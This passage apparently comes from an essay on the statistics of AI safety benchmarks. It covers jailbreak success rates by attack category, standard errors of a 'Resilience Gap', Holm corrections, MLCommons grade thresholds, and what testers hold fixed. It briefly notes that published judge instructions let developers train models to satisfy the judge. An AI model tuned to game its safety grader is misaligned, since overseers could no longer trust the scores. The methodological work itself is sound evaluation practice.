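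Unsafe rates varied widely by attack category. Role-play and templates had the highest rate, at 35.7%, and structured wrappers reached 32.8%. Encoding, direct override and two kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Under attack, unsafe rates became more similar across hazards. The rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

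The plain rates by hazard are based on very few responses. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192, from eight models each answering 24 requests. For sexual content, the standard error of the plain rate alone is at least 2.9 points, larger than the 2.64-point fall (own calculations).

The "design study" mentioned earlier is a G-study in generalizability theory, and the D-study is still to come. Maple and colleagues have already identified the 24 plain requests per hazard as the smallest sample and the easiest to enlarge.

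### What 264 requests can show

For a model that answers 11% of plain requests unsafely, the standard error is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 264) = 0.019

or about 2 percentage points. For one hazard, with 24 requests, it is 6.4 points. A model measured at 11% overall could therefore easily have a true rate of 8% or 14%, and a result for one hazard could be off by 12 points. Reducing the overall standard error to 1 point would take about 980 plain requests (own calculations).

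GPT-OSS 120B had a Resilience Gap of 3.3 points. That is less than twice the standard error of the plain rate, but the gap has a standard error of its own. Both conditions use the same requests, so the calculation has to start from the difference on each request:

Var(gap) = [Var(plain) + Var(attacked) − 2 × Cov(plain, attacked)] / 264

Here "plain" is 1 if the model answers the request without an attack and 0 if it doesn't, and "attacked" is the share of the 11 attacks that succeed on that request. The covariance is positive if attacks succeed more often, on average, on the requests the model answers without an attack than on the others.

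| Correlation between the two conditions | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for a gap of 3.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pairing does not help) | 2.4 points | −1.4 to 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 points | −0.7 to 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 points | −0.1 to 6.7 |

(Own calculation from the average rates for all eight models, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same request under different attacks.)

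Pairing helps, but at these correlations the gap could still be zero. The correlation could also be negative, for example if a model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak but answers some plain requests. In that case, pairing could make the estimate of the gap less precise than using separate sets of requests would.

The table treats the 11 attacks as fixed. A Resilience Gap compares the same model with and without attacks, so the attacks' general strength doesn't cancel as it does when two models are compared. If a model's rates vary between attacks as much as the category averages do, the choice of 11 attacks adds about 3 points to the standard error (my rough calculation). Grading errors could also create a small gap, because responses to attacks are harder to grade. A false-positive rate 4 points higher on attacked responses than on plain ones would be enough. GPT-OSS 120B's gap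 of 3.3 points is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks affect it at all, but a gap near 21 points is far too large for sampling error to explain.

### Intervals, probabilities and tiers

When two models are close, readers need an interval for the difference between them, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Suppose Birch's rate is 3% and Aster's is 6%, each with an independent standard error of 0.85 points. Their 95% intervals, 1.3% to 4.7% and 4.3% to 7.7%, overlap. But the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.4 points, which excludes zero.

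Now add two more invented models, Cedar at 4% and Dogwood at 12%, with the same standard error for every difference.

| Pair | Gap | 95% interval | Chance the order is right | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Cedar | 1 point | −1.4 to 3.4 | 80% | No |
| Cedar and Aster | 2 points | −0.4 to 4.4 | 95% | No |
| Birch and Aster | 3 points | 0.6 to 5.4 | 99% | Yes |
| Aster and Dogwood | 6 points | 3.6 to 8.4 | Over 99.9% | Yes |

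(Illustrative, own calculation. Dogwood also differs significantly from Birch and Cedar.)

The fourth column gives the chance that each pair is in the right order, assuming that gaps of every size were equally plausible before the test. A significance test doesn't give a decision-maker this probability. An 80% chance may be enough to choose between two equally priced models, but not to announce that one is safer. The complete order of the four models can't be more certain than its least certain pair, so it has at most an 80% chance of being right.

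A tester with real data can estimate these chances by resampling the requests and counting how often each model comes out ahead. If the claim extends to other attacks and judges, the resampling or standard error has to include them too. Zhang's intervals, for instance, account only for the choice of requests.

*Tiers* group together models that the test can't separate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, shows two unusually clear tiers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This puts the first two well above the others but can't rank the first two against each other.

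Tiers are harder to draw when models form a continuous series. In the invented example, Cedar doesn't differ significantly from Birch or Aster, but Birch and Aster differ significantly from each other. Putting all three in one tier hides the difference between Birch and Aster, while drawing a line on either side of Cedar implies a difference that the data don't support. Overlapping tiers avoid both problems. Birch gets the letter A, Cedar AB, Aster B and Dogwood C, and two models differ significantly only if they share no letter.

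A simpler option is to publish the smallest gap the test can detect. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge test with 899 questions, advises against ranking models less than about 2 points apart. That threshold is about right if two models differ on 9% of the questions, but it rises to 3.6 points if they differ on 30% (own calculation). A single threshold for a whole table should therefore be based on the pairs of models that differ on the most questions.

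### Correcting for many comparisons

A ranking of 54 models contains 1,431 pairs. If all the models were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 72 false differences on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% among the pairs, as in the earlier example with eight models. A gap would then have to be 4.1 standard errors, instead of about 2, to count as significant (own calculations).

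The *Holm correction*, which the agent-benchmark study used, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a less strict threshold than the last. With six pairs, the smallest must be below 5%/6, the next below 5%/5, and so on until one fails. In the invented example, the p-value for Birch and Aster is 0.012. Bonferroni would not count that difference as significant, because its threshold is 5%/6, or 0.0083. In Holm's order the p-value comes fourth, so it only has to be below 5%/3, or 0.017.

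Someone who only wants to know whether a new version improves on the previous one doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons if they chose that comparison before seeing the results. The correction matters most for people who search the table for interesting differences.

The first-place result warrants extra caution because the model's position is partly luck. If 54 equally safe models had independent errors of the same size, the best score would be about 2.3 standard errors better than the true value (own calculation). Retesting the top few models on new requests would remove most of this bias.

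### Grades and their edges

MLCommons bases its published grades on the ratio of a model's unsafe rate to that of a reference model. The reference is the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe rate if the reference is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Unsafe rate of at most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 | Up to 5% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 5% to 15% |
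| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to below 3 | 15% to 30% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 30% or more |

(The last column is illustrative.)

Grades keep readers from treating the gap between 8.1% and 8.4% as meaningful, and they give buyers a simple rule. But models with rates of 5.1% and 14.9% both get Good, even though one gives unsafe responses nearly three times as often, while models at 14.9% and 15.1% get different grades.

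Sampling error can easily move a model across the edge between two grades. Suppose a model's true rate on plain requests is 14% and the reference's is 10%, so the correct grade is Good. With 264 requests, the model has about a 32% chance of getting Fair if the reference's rate is known exactly. Allowing for independent error in the reference raises the chance to 39% (illustrative, own calculation). Errors in the reference also affect many models at once. If the reference's measured rate happens to be 8%, the edge between Good and Fair falls from 15% to 12%, and every model with a rate between 12% and 15% drops from Good to Fair.

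The judges' false alarms, which pull ratios toward 1 as shown earlier, also tend to put too many models in the Good grade. Publishing the rate, its interval and the chance of each neighboring grade alongside the grade itself would keep the results simple and show which models are borderline. For example, a report could read "Good, with a 35% chance of Fair".

### Saying what stayed the same

Results from two versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score of text models fell by 19.81 points under attack in version 0.5. The fall was 7.57 points in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a large improvement, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

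A ranking should therefore come with a list of what the tester held fixed:

- the exact model versions, test dates and generation settings
- the requests, the attacks and the budget for each attack
- the counting rule, the number of tries and any weights
- the judge model, its full instructions and the policy it applied
- the treatment of ambiguous, missing and unreadable verdicts

Weights need particular attention in a composite score because they can change which model ranks first. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. Suppose Aster refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while Birch refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a weighted average, Birch leads by 91.7 to 90 if refusals count twice as much as answers, but Aster leads by 92 to 91 if they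 count four times as much (illustrative, own calculation).

Gautam and colleagues also ask testers to state what a result does not show, such as general safety or legal compliance. In their comparison of two model families, Borealis scored higher than Gemma 3 at all four sizes. The lead was 6 to 14 points at the three larger sizes but only 0.8 points at the smallest, which was within the variation between reruns. Yet on language scenarios, Borealis had a higher rate of the most severe failures at three of the four sizes. Gautam and colleagues published the overall gaps, the gaps by category and the rates of severe failure together because no single ranking fit all of them.

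Khan and Hadfield-Menell would have testers also report the scorers and benchmarks they considered but did not use. Otherwise a developer could try several and publish only the one that gave the best rank.

Published jailbreak attacks can help attackers, and published judge instructions let developers train models to satisfy the judge. MLCommons withholds both but lets authorized reviewers inspect them. It also adopted a rule that sensitive results for individual models should appear only with margins of error, but the first version of its benchmark couldn't meet that rule for individual hazards.
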